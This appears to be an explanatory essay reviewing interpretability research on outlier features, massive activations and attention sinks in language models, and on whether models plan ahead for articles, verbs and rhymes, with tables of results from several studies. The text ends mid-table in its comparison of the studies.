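- Weight decay pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. With a strong setting, 8-bit conversion cost 0.09% of performance. With a setting a hundred times weaker, it cost 1.36%.
- Gradient clipping limits the size of the gradient that training uses to update the weights. Adding it to the run with the weakest decay eliminated the loss.
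- The number format used in training also mattered. Two common 16-bit formats are fp16 and bf16, and bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes with less precision. Models trained in fp16 suffered more from quantization.
- More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, generally made quantization more harmful.

None of these variants had an outlier feature at the original cutoff of 6. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 4.2, a variant with fp16 and fairly weak weight decay had six outlier features, which affected about two thirds of its layers. The other 6-billion-parameter variants had none. At this lower cutoff, training choices can therefore determine whether models with the same size and architecture have outliers.

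I don't think these four settings fully explain the contrast with OPT, though, because even the worst variant lost less than 2%. Training length may explain part of the difference, since the variants stopped at 75,000 steps and the damage from quantization was still growing with training. Architecture may matter too, but the experiments didn't vary it.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

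*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described a rarer and more extreme kind of outlier. A massive activation is a single value, at one position and in one dimension, that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 values in a short text qualified. The largest was around 2,000, while the median was 0.2. These activations occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

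Unlike a massive activation, an outlier feature is a dimension with large values at many positions. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked two LLaMA2 models and found no outlier features in the dimensions with massive activations, so evidence about massive activations may not apply to Dettmers's outliers.

Massive activations have no known threshold in model size. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA2-70B, including a small GPT-2 that they trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Within a network, massive activations appear abruptly, in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to one layer.

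Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how an early MLP can create them. For the affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B, the MLP's output in a massive dimension $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a direction that the massive dimensions share, and $\lambda_k$ is unusually large. A token whose vector points along $s$ therefore gets huge values in all these dimensions at once. The residual stream carries them through the middle layers until one or a few late layers add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), an approximation behind this kind of account holds in only a few models. That paper instead found a single input dimension that triggers massive activations once its value is extreme enough.

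These values are closely connected to attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that absorbs this unused attention. Massive activations make a token well suited to this role. Before each attention step, the model divides the token's vector by its overall size. If one or two entries are enormous, the others shrink almost to zero, and the result is nearly the same for every text. In LLaMA2-7B, what the heads copied from these tokens was also almost constant.

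Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this with two interventions on LLaMA2-7B. Setting the massive activations to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values over other texts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94%. The model depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

Dettmers and colleagues had earlier found that setting outlier features to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random dimensions. They didn't try setting the features to their average values instead, so these might also be little more than constants that later layers rely on. Dettmers suggested in the blog post that outliers help the model remove irrelevant features, but described these ideas as speculative.

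Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that a constant target for attention, called a sink, prevents over-mixing. Each attention step blends information from different tokens, and too much blending over many layers would make their vectors hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink adds very little to a token's vector, which limits the blending.

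### Giving the model another way to do it

If massive activations exist to serve this purpose, a model with a built-in alternative shouldn't need them. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 an extra key and value, learned in training and independent of the text. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed equally well. They remained when the extra key and value were fixed at zero, so a place to put unused attention wasn't enough by itself to remove them.

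Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested a different change at a larger scale. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, multiplied each head's output $Y$ by a learned gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Here $X$ is the layer's input, $W$ contains the gate's weights, $\sigma$ again gives numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near zero switches the head off for that token, whichever tokens the head attends to. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity improved slightly, from 6.18 to 6.13, with no increase in parameters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gates also suppress massive activations in models with 410 million and about a billion parameters.

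However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that rearranging the normalisation steps suppressed massive activations but left the sinks, and that either could be absent without harming language modelling. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate halved the largest activations, while attention to sinks fell by only 17%, which was within the variation between random seeds. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks even in small models. It found none, however, in models of up to 1 billion parameters when their attention weights didn't have to add up to 1.

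Many recent models still have massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them in Llama 3 and in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Outliers also still cause problems in 4-bit training, according to *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026). Outside researchers can't check the leading closed models for outliers because those models' activations are not public.

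I think massive activations are part of a real mechanism, because the models that have them break without them. But I think their extreme size is a by-product of design and training, since other models do the same job without massive activations. The case that Dettmers's outlier features are a distinct mechanism is weaker, because nobody has shown what they compute.

Both kinds have clear precursors in models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. Dettmers nevertheless warned researchers not to generalise from transformers below 6.7 billion parameters to those above. He also proposed that they measure outliers in several small models and extrapolate along perplexity. This proposal fits the evidence better than the warning does, but it would work only for models with similar training. Researchers extrapolating from the Fairseq models would have predicted outliers throughout Cohere's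 52-billion-parameter model, which had none.

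## Choosing "a" or "an" for a word not yet written

An induction head uses text the model has already read. Some models also seem to prepare for words they haven't written yet, and the simplest case is the choice between "a" and "an".

The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is ..." could end well with "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper". The article depends on the first sound of the next word, but the model has to write the article before that word. If it reliably writes "an accountant", it has probably selected "accountant" by the time it reaches "is". It might instead have learned to associate "financial records" directly with "an", so researchers need causal tests to distinguish these explanations.

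Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require two things before they call this planning:

- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In the example, a representation of "accountant" at "is" causes the model to write "accountant" two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to choose the words that lead up to the planned word. In the example, it causes the model to write "an".

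A model can plan a later word without using that plan to choose the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the word in between would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

A probe can't establish either kind. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal.

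### Transcoders and feature circuits

To find the representation of "accountant", researchers need to split a layer's activations into readable parts. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one MLP but does its work through a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Given the MLP's input $h$, a transcoder computes

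$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde m = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of feature activations, $\tilde m$ is the imitation of the MLP's output, and $f$ sets negative entries to zero. Training sets the remaining quantities. It rewards a close imitation and penalises large values in $z$, and this penalty keeps most features at zero. The transcoders for the models in this study have 163,840 features per layer.

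Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises. They can also test its effect by changing its activation, which turns $z$ into $z'$, and adding $W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$ to the real MLP's output.

A feature circuit shows how the features affect one another on one particular input. Researchers build it in four steps:

1. They replace every MLP with its transcoder and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as a fixed error term. On this input, the result behaves exactly like the original model.
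2. They hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values for this input. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the error terms.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes directly to each later one. For a path straight along the residual stream, this is $z_s\,(u_t^\top v_s)$, where $z_s$ is the earlier feature's activation, $v_s$ is the direction it writes and $u_t$ is the direction the later feature reads.
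4. They drop the weakest features and links, then group features with similar meanings by hand.

The circuit can't explain why an attention head attended where it did, because step 2 fixes the attention patterns in advance. The error terms can also contain parts of the mechanism that the transcoders missed.

In the largest model that Hanna and Ameisen analysed this way, the circuit for the example runs from "accountant" features to features that promote the start of that word. These activate features that promote an article, which raise the score for "an".

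### What changes between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family on descriptions of 458 professions and objects. Of these, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore scored the two articles separately. Each prompt started with one solved example, because the models otherwise tended to write something other than an article.

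A second task required a small subtraction. "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there ..." should continue with "is 1", while any larger remainder takes "are". All five models did well on the more common forms, "a" and "are". They differed on the rarer ones:

| Parameters | Writes "an" when correct | Writes "is" when correct | Active planning features in "an" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | never | rarely or never | very few |
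| 4B | sometimes | just under half the time | many in successes, far fewer in failures |
| 8B | more often | always | many in successes, far fewer in failures |
| 14B | more than 80% | always | many in both |

The rise is smooth for "an" but steep for "is", whose score goes from just under half to perfect between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both scores depend on which word the model ranks first. If the probability of "an" rose from 5% to 45% while "a" stayed ahead, the score would remain at zero. So the flat result for the two smallest models doesn't rule out improvement between them.

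To test the circuits, Hanna and Ameisen automatically selected each example's planning features. These had to be active at "is" and either promote the planned word or respond strongly to texts that contain it. Where a model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero, and the probability of that article fell. Where a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of the right article rose sharply. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. The fall and the rise both occurred almost entirely in examples that needed "an". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the planning features only to override it.

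The multiplication also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models already have a path from the noun to the article, but they often fail to activate the noun strongly enough to use that path. Hanna and Ameisen call this weak form of the mechanism a "nascent" circuit.

An "accountant" feature might raise the score for "an" only because the direction it writes happens to resemble the output direction for "an", with no step that works back from the noun to its article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions with all the other features frozen, which left only the direct path to the output. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying by five now hurt as often as it helped, so a simple word association of this kind can't account for the results. When they amplified the same features in unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the planned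 noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

The same interventions worked on the verb in "is 1 dog left", which the model is much less likely to process as a single long word. The model could still be doing this with "an accountant" because the phrase is so common.

The ability doesn't extend evenly to other languages. In Spanish, models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, and none wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. They had few planning features for these sentences. Chinese has measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. On ten Chinese sentences, swapping the planning features of one sentence for those of another produced the matching measure word from about 20% to 52% of the time, generally rising with model size. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan case by case.

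### "There are 1 dog"

The smaller models could subtract but didn't use the result to choose the verb. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether poor subtraction explained the wrong verbs by supplying the verb and letting the models finish the sentence. Every model produced the right number after the right verb, and the smaller models still did so almost every time after the wrong one, which led to sentences like "there are 1 dog".

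However, these errors don't show that a small model already has the answer when it reaches "there". It may do the subtraction only after the verb, when it has to produce the number. In that case it lacks both the early representation and the link from the number to the verb.

The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters made a different mistake. When given the wrong verb, they often changed the number to agree with it, and after "is" they tended to write "1" whatever the sum was. Larger models seem more sensitive to agreement in both directions, so some of the improvement on this task may come from better grammar rather than better planning.

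Here too, size isn't the only thing that matters. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base models, which haven't had the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The base models were slightly better at "an". They could also do the subtraction, but they never became reliable at "is", even at 14 billion parameters, a size at which the instruction-tuned model was reliable. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to training data, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

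### An article shift in all 23 models

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It describes implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. The evidence comes from testing 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on rhymes and short questions.

For the questions, they paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". They recorded a model's activations near the end of 13 questions about each noun and computed a steering vector from the averages:

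$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{heart}} - \bar h_{\text{eye}})$$

They then asked a new question whose answer was "an eye" and added $s$ at a single token near the end of the question, using the layer and position where steering worked best for each model. The answers contained "heart" and "a" more often, and "an" less often. Steering in the opposite direction had the opposite effect. The article shifted this way in all 23 models.

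The two studies mostly measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a model ranks "an" first without steering. Maar and colleagues asked whether the frequency of "an" changes when they steer the model towards another noun. An increase in the probability of "an" from 10% to 20% counts as a shift in the second study, but a model with either probability would score zero in the first.

Maar and colleagues also made the task easier. Their prompt included one solved example with "a" and one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen's prompts had a single example, usually with "a". They kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models had answered correctly, and used common nouns like "owl" and "river". These choices probably explain why even their smallest models wrote "an" often enough that steering could make it rarer. The smallest models in the two studies also come from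 different families, and nobody has run both tests on the same small models.

A more serious problem with treating the article shift as proof of planning is that the two nouns in each pair always take different articles. If a model represents "the answer starts with a vowel" separately from the answer itself, the steering vector contains both. The vector may also contain much of what distinguishes questions about eyes from questions about hearts, in which case adding it is a bit like asking a different question. A model that had only associated certain questions with "an" would then pass the test. Steering between two nouns with the same article, such as "eye" and "ear", would be a useful control, since the noun should change and the article shouldn't.

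Maar and colleagues did look for such a shortcut in a small subtraction experiment, but only on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. On a question about seven keys, four of them lost, steering made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time, instead of the correct "are 3". When they supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone didn't explain the wrong answer. But on average, steering from "3" to "1" changed the verb only 9.4% of the time. Steering in the other direction changed the verb 52.8% of the time but never produced the target number, which looks more like steering the verb than steering a planned answer.

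Maar and colleagues found weaker planning in smaller models and consider their results consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's, which seems right. Most likely, models with about 1 billion parameters have some link from the upcoming noun to its article, and this link becomes strong enough in larger models to override the default.

The blog post *We found an neuron in GPT-2* gives some support to this with a test of GPT-2 Large, an older model with less than 1 billion parameters. The prompt described someone picking a pear from a pear tree and ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%, and changing "apple" to "lemon" made it predict "a" instead. Restoring a single unit in a late layer recovered half of the difference between the two articles. But "apple" is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to come up with the noun. In ordinary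 text where "an" occurred 12,000 times, the model predicted it only 1,500 times.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found signs of planning in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that was writing code. To sort a list by the second item in each entry, the model wrote a comma after the list's name and later the index "1". Suppressing a feature that promotes "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The model showed no such preparation on other code. The feature that promotes "1" is in the model's first layer, after little computation, so it may be closer to a learned association with the word "sorted" than to a plan.

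### Why planning might come late

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a model to learn and reduces its loss only slightly. The model has to represent the coming word early and learn how that word constrains the text before it, and these constraints differ for articles, verbs and rhymes. A small model can improve in easier ways first.

Judging by the counts in the GPT-2 post, predicting "an" better would lower a model's average loss very little. "An" made up 12,000 of about 10 million tokens, or roughly one in 830. If a model raised its probability for "an" from 20% to 80% wherever the word occurred, its loss would fall by $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ nats on each of those tokens but only about 0.0017 nats per token overall. An induction head helps with any repeated sequence, so the training pressure to form one early is much stronger.

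Their other explanation is teacher forcing, the standard way of training language models. The model minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where every $x$ comes from the training text and never from the model's own output. If the model expects "a" and the text has "an", it pays for that one error. It then gets the correct "an" as input before it has to predict "accountant". When a model generates text by itself, nobody corrects the article, and it must continue from its own mistake.

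Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to look ahead. They gave models a graph in which several paths lead away from a central point, and asked for the path to a given goal. The task is easy if the model traces the path back from the goal. But under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct path so far during training, so it can predict nearly every step by looking up which point follows the last one. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the models never learned to get it right. Training them to predict several tokens without seeing the ones in between solved the problem in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy didn't work consistently, but still counts it as evidence against teacher forcing.

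Next-token training can still teach a model to prepare for later tokens. Later positions can attend to earlier ones, so an error on a later token can change what the model learns to compute at earlier positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this pre-caching. They also describe a second route. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at another. The "accountant" features at "is" could arise this way. They are useful after "an", when the model has to predict the noun, and Hanna and Ameisen found that they represent the word itself and aren't specific to planning.

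Teacher forcing seems to me a weaker explanation for articles than for longer plans. At "is", a representation of "accountant" helps predict the next token, so ordinary training reinforces it immediately. Teacher forcing removes only the extra penalty of having to continue after the wrong article. The representation reduces the loss only slightly, and that probably matters more here.

Researchers could test the two explanations separately. To test the first, they could train models of the same size on texts with different proportions of sentences that need "an". If the saving in loss is what matters, models that see more of these sentences should learn to plan at a smaller size. To test the second, they could keep the size and the text fixed and change only the training objective, by making the model predict several tokens at once or training it on its own output. *Thinking into the Future*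 reports that training a model to look several tokens ahead internally improves its performance on mazes and Sudoku, but a fair test would have to check whether it also lowers the model size at which "an" becomes reliable.

A third experiment would block pre-caching. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, did this with "myopic" training, in which errors on later tokens can't affect what the model learns to compute at earlier positions. They found that myopic training did little harm to models the size of GPT-2, but that larger models relied more on pre-caching. If the "accountant" features at "is" still appear under myopic training, their usefulness for predicting the next word is enough to explain them. If they don't, the model must have learned them at least partly because they help predict later words.

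## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, while a couplet's rhyme depends on the last word of the second line, often six or more tokens after the model starts writing that line. A model could write most of the line without regard to its ending and find a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, which researchers call improvisation. Or it could choose a rhyme before it starts the line and write words that lead up to it.

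### "Rabbit" at the line break

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, which hasn't published the model's size. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

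The researchers expected to find improvisation. They traced the circuit behind "rabbit" using a transcoder with 30 million features that covers all the layers together, and found that important parts of it ran through the line break, the token that separates the two lines:

1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for its sound.
2. The sound features activate features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". These are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.
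3. When the model is about to write "like", the "rabbit" features activate others that typically precede a comparison.
4. Just before the end of the line, the "rabbit" features activate features that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit". The comparison disappeared too, so the features influenced the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, the model restructured the line to end in "green".

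They also varied the token at which they intervened. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding "green" changed the second line's last word only when they did it at the line break. But the features they suppressed were active only there, so this doesn't show that no other position matters. Maar and colleagues point out that the analysis left out the activations at the last word of the first line, which also contain the rhyme sound.

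This evidence comes from few examples. The detailed circuit comes from a single couplet. In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words in every poem, there were 50 trials and the 95% interval is roughly 56% to 81%. One line that they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Without any injection, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed the others or because the model doesn't always plan.

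The same behaviour seems to recur in a later model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into readable text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which presents the method, gives an example in which this text describes Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet on "rabbit" before it reaches that word. However, the original example had been public since March 2025, so the newer model may have seen it in training.

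### Finding the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in the Qwen-3 models they had tested on "a" and "an". To avoid couplets the models might have memorised, they had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 write 985 new first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and smaller ones generally did worse. Its rate rises to about 80% if vowel-only matches such as "craze" and "page" also count. After a line ending in "breath", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "A shadow that creeps through the darkness of death", while the smallest model ended its line with "kind".

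In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit that does most of its work late in the line. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid":

1. The model writes the first part of the second line with little sign of planning.
2. As it nears the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
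3. These features make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's ending.
4. The heads copy the features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they eventually raise the score for a rhyming word.

When the researchers amplified the features in step 2 near the start of the line, models above 0.6 billion parameters produced a rhyme more than two tokens early. Sometimes they produced several, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers reversed the same features, these models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had rhymed before.

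This is closer to improvisation than to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. But the sound features at the end of the first line could influence words before the rhyme in the second, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this separately. They suppressed those features and amplified the ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, and the steered lines departed from the original sooner than randomly sampled lines did. In the two smallest models, steering changed the line no more than random sampling did.

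Hanna and Ameisen tested whether steering a model towards a new rhyme also made the rest of the line fit that rhyme better. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line. Steering had changed the words before the rhyme, but those words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. By their definition, this is forward planning with little backward planning.

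The larger models showed some signs of planning for a particular word. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had an active feature for the last word of a phrase, such as "in the night", before it started the phrase. Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while models continued unrelated children's stories. Some outputs included a suitable lead-in, such as "had a recurring dream" for the word "dream", and this was more common in larger models. But even at 14 billion parameters, only 10% of outputs contained the word, led up to it and remained coherent. These phrases are only a few tokens long, so the mechanism may be closer to planning "an accountant" than to planning a whole line.

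### Steering towards another rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues ran a much broader set of tests with simpler tools. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. They computed steering vectors from 85 of the lines in each family by taking the difference between average activations, as they did for "a" and "an". They tested on the other 20, sampling 50 completions of each.

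Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. Most of them then produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The main exceptions were two base models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, that rhymed poorly even without steering.

If changing the activation at the first line's last word changes the rhyme, that doesn't by itself establish planning. Any model that rhymes must use the sound of that word at some point, so the intervention will change the rhyme even in a model that attends to the word only when it needs a rhyme.

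Maar and colleagues therefore added a regeneration test. One model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a line that ended in "brick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete the remaining text. If it still tends to choose an "-ick" word, the earlier words in the line must lead towards one. Every model returned to the original rhyme family more often than chance, which they estimated from how often the other families appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at nearly the same rate as normal lines led to theirs.

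Hanna and Ameisen's test was less sensitive to small effects, so this result may not contradict theirs. They kept the first line in place and continued to steer, and both could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both influences. They also compared each line with chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen compared the steered line with the original.

Even so, regeneration above chance can come from the last few words alone. When steered towards "-ight", Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, ended a line with "bathed in a golden light". The word "golden" could account for most of the preparation. The researchers computed the steering vector from lines ending in "light", "bright" and "night", so it may also contain some of the meaning those words share, which would make "golden" more likely even without a plan to rhyme.

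Steering at the line break, by contrast, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. Even without steering, a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night" becomes active on both the last word of the first line and the line break after it. It isn't active on the line break after the second line, where the model no longer needs the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not specifically to the line break.

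In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information into the second line. Maar and colleagues replaced only these heads' outputs with the ones they produce under steering. Across four couplets, this reproduced 59–93% of steering's effect on the model's choice between the old and new endings. Both heads attend to the last word as well as the line break, so this model doesn't rely on the line break alone.

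Neither Gemma model has shown as much control over specific words as Lindsey and colleagues reported for Haiku. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "light" and "night", they shifted the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma models may therefore mainly represent the sound of the rhyme at the line break, while Haiku also represents candidate words.

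### From the last word to the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

They began with probes. For 1,000 couplets, they recorded activations while each model wrote the second line, and trained linear probes to predict its last word. They tested the probes on 200 other couplets. Because information about the rhyme could be present everywhere after the first line, they compared the line break with the first token of the second line. Their measure was the largest difference in accuracy at any layer $\ell$:

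$$\max_\ell \big[\text{acc}_\ell(\text{line break}) - \text{acc}_\ell(\text{first token of line 2})\big]$$

In the Gemma 3 family, this difference rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families, models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear difference, but the largest ones did. Taking each model's best layer favours deeper models, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.38.

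Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". Each prompt also included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". At one token, they patched activations from the "fear" version into a run on the "fright" version. With the patch, the model could continue with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

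Here is the percentage of completions that took the other line's rhyme when every layer was patched at one position. Each percentage is from 100 completions.

| Model family | Parameters | Patch at last word | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 | 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 | 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 | 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 | 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 | 32B | 76% | 1% |
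| Gemma 3 | 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen-3, the effect at the last word rises steadily with model size, probably because the larger models rhyme better. The effect at the line break is close to zero in every model except Gemma 3 27B.

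When Gemma 3 27B was patched one layer at a time, only the last word affected the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, its influence dropped sharply and that of the line break rose. Patching the line break at layer 33 redirected 63% of rhymes, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. This is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Still, none of 100 completions changed in the 12-billion-parameter model, and that difference is much too large to be sampling noise.

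Ma and Rui checked the result with steering vectors computed from 1,000 lines across ten rhyme schemes. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B produced the target rhyme 85–95% of the time. Steering at the line break had almost no effect in Qwen-3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B.

Most of the transfer in Gemma 3 27B goes through five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them attend almost entirely to the last word. Ma and Rui changed the last word's activations, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into a normal run. This redirected 57% of rhymes, 90% as many as replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

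In a simpler version of the test, changing one, two or three of the heads did almost nothing, but changing all five redirected 46% of rhymes. This result doesn't show that a model with three such heads would lack the mechanism, because the unchanged heads were still supplying the original rhyme.

Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their experiments don't show whether Gemma 3 27B uses the line break to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. The regeneration tests suggest that it does. Maar and colleagues got similar regeneration rates in this model whether they steered at the last word or at the line break. When they blocked later tokens from attending to both positions, the model could no longer complete the task well. It still planned well when they blocked only one, although regeneration was highest with both available. The line break is therefore useful to this model but not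 essential.

### Small models at the line break

Nainani and colleagues also tested a single couplet. They gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which answered with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of the features they tested met their criteria for planning. The circuit for "habit" combined features for sounds with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab" and "must". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

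In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran much larger tests on small base models. In one, he amplified a feature for "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B and suppressed features for the natural rhyme. The next line began with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the town, she went about", but the rhyme didn't follow the steering. Steering Llama 3.2 1B had a similar result. In both models, then, the signal affected the next token and was gone by the end of the line.

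When Jacopin counted only lines without the injected word, "around", the number whose last word rhymed with it fell from 17 to 0 under steering. Counting all lines would have suggested that steering increased rhyming, since the number rose from 21 to 38. But many of those lines contained "around", and some ended on it. Other steering experiments that count words from the target rhyme family could have the same problem if the injected word can appear in the output.

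Jacopin also used activation patching, so this part of the result doesn't depend on the choice of features. He took pairs of four-line poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, and swapped the activations at the line break after that word. With every layer patched, 11 of 1,260 final lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without patching. That difference could be due to chance, and the experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so they contained some information about the last word, but Gemma 2 2B didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

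### Why the conclusions differ

The papers use the word "planning" for different findings:

| Work | What counts as evidence | Models and samples | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Changing a representation changes the rhyme and makes the words before it suit the new rhyme | Five Qwen-3 models up to 14B, 985 first lines | Planning emerges with scale |
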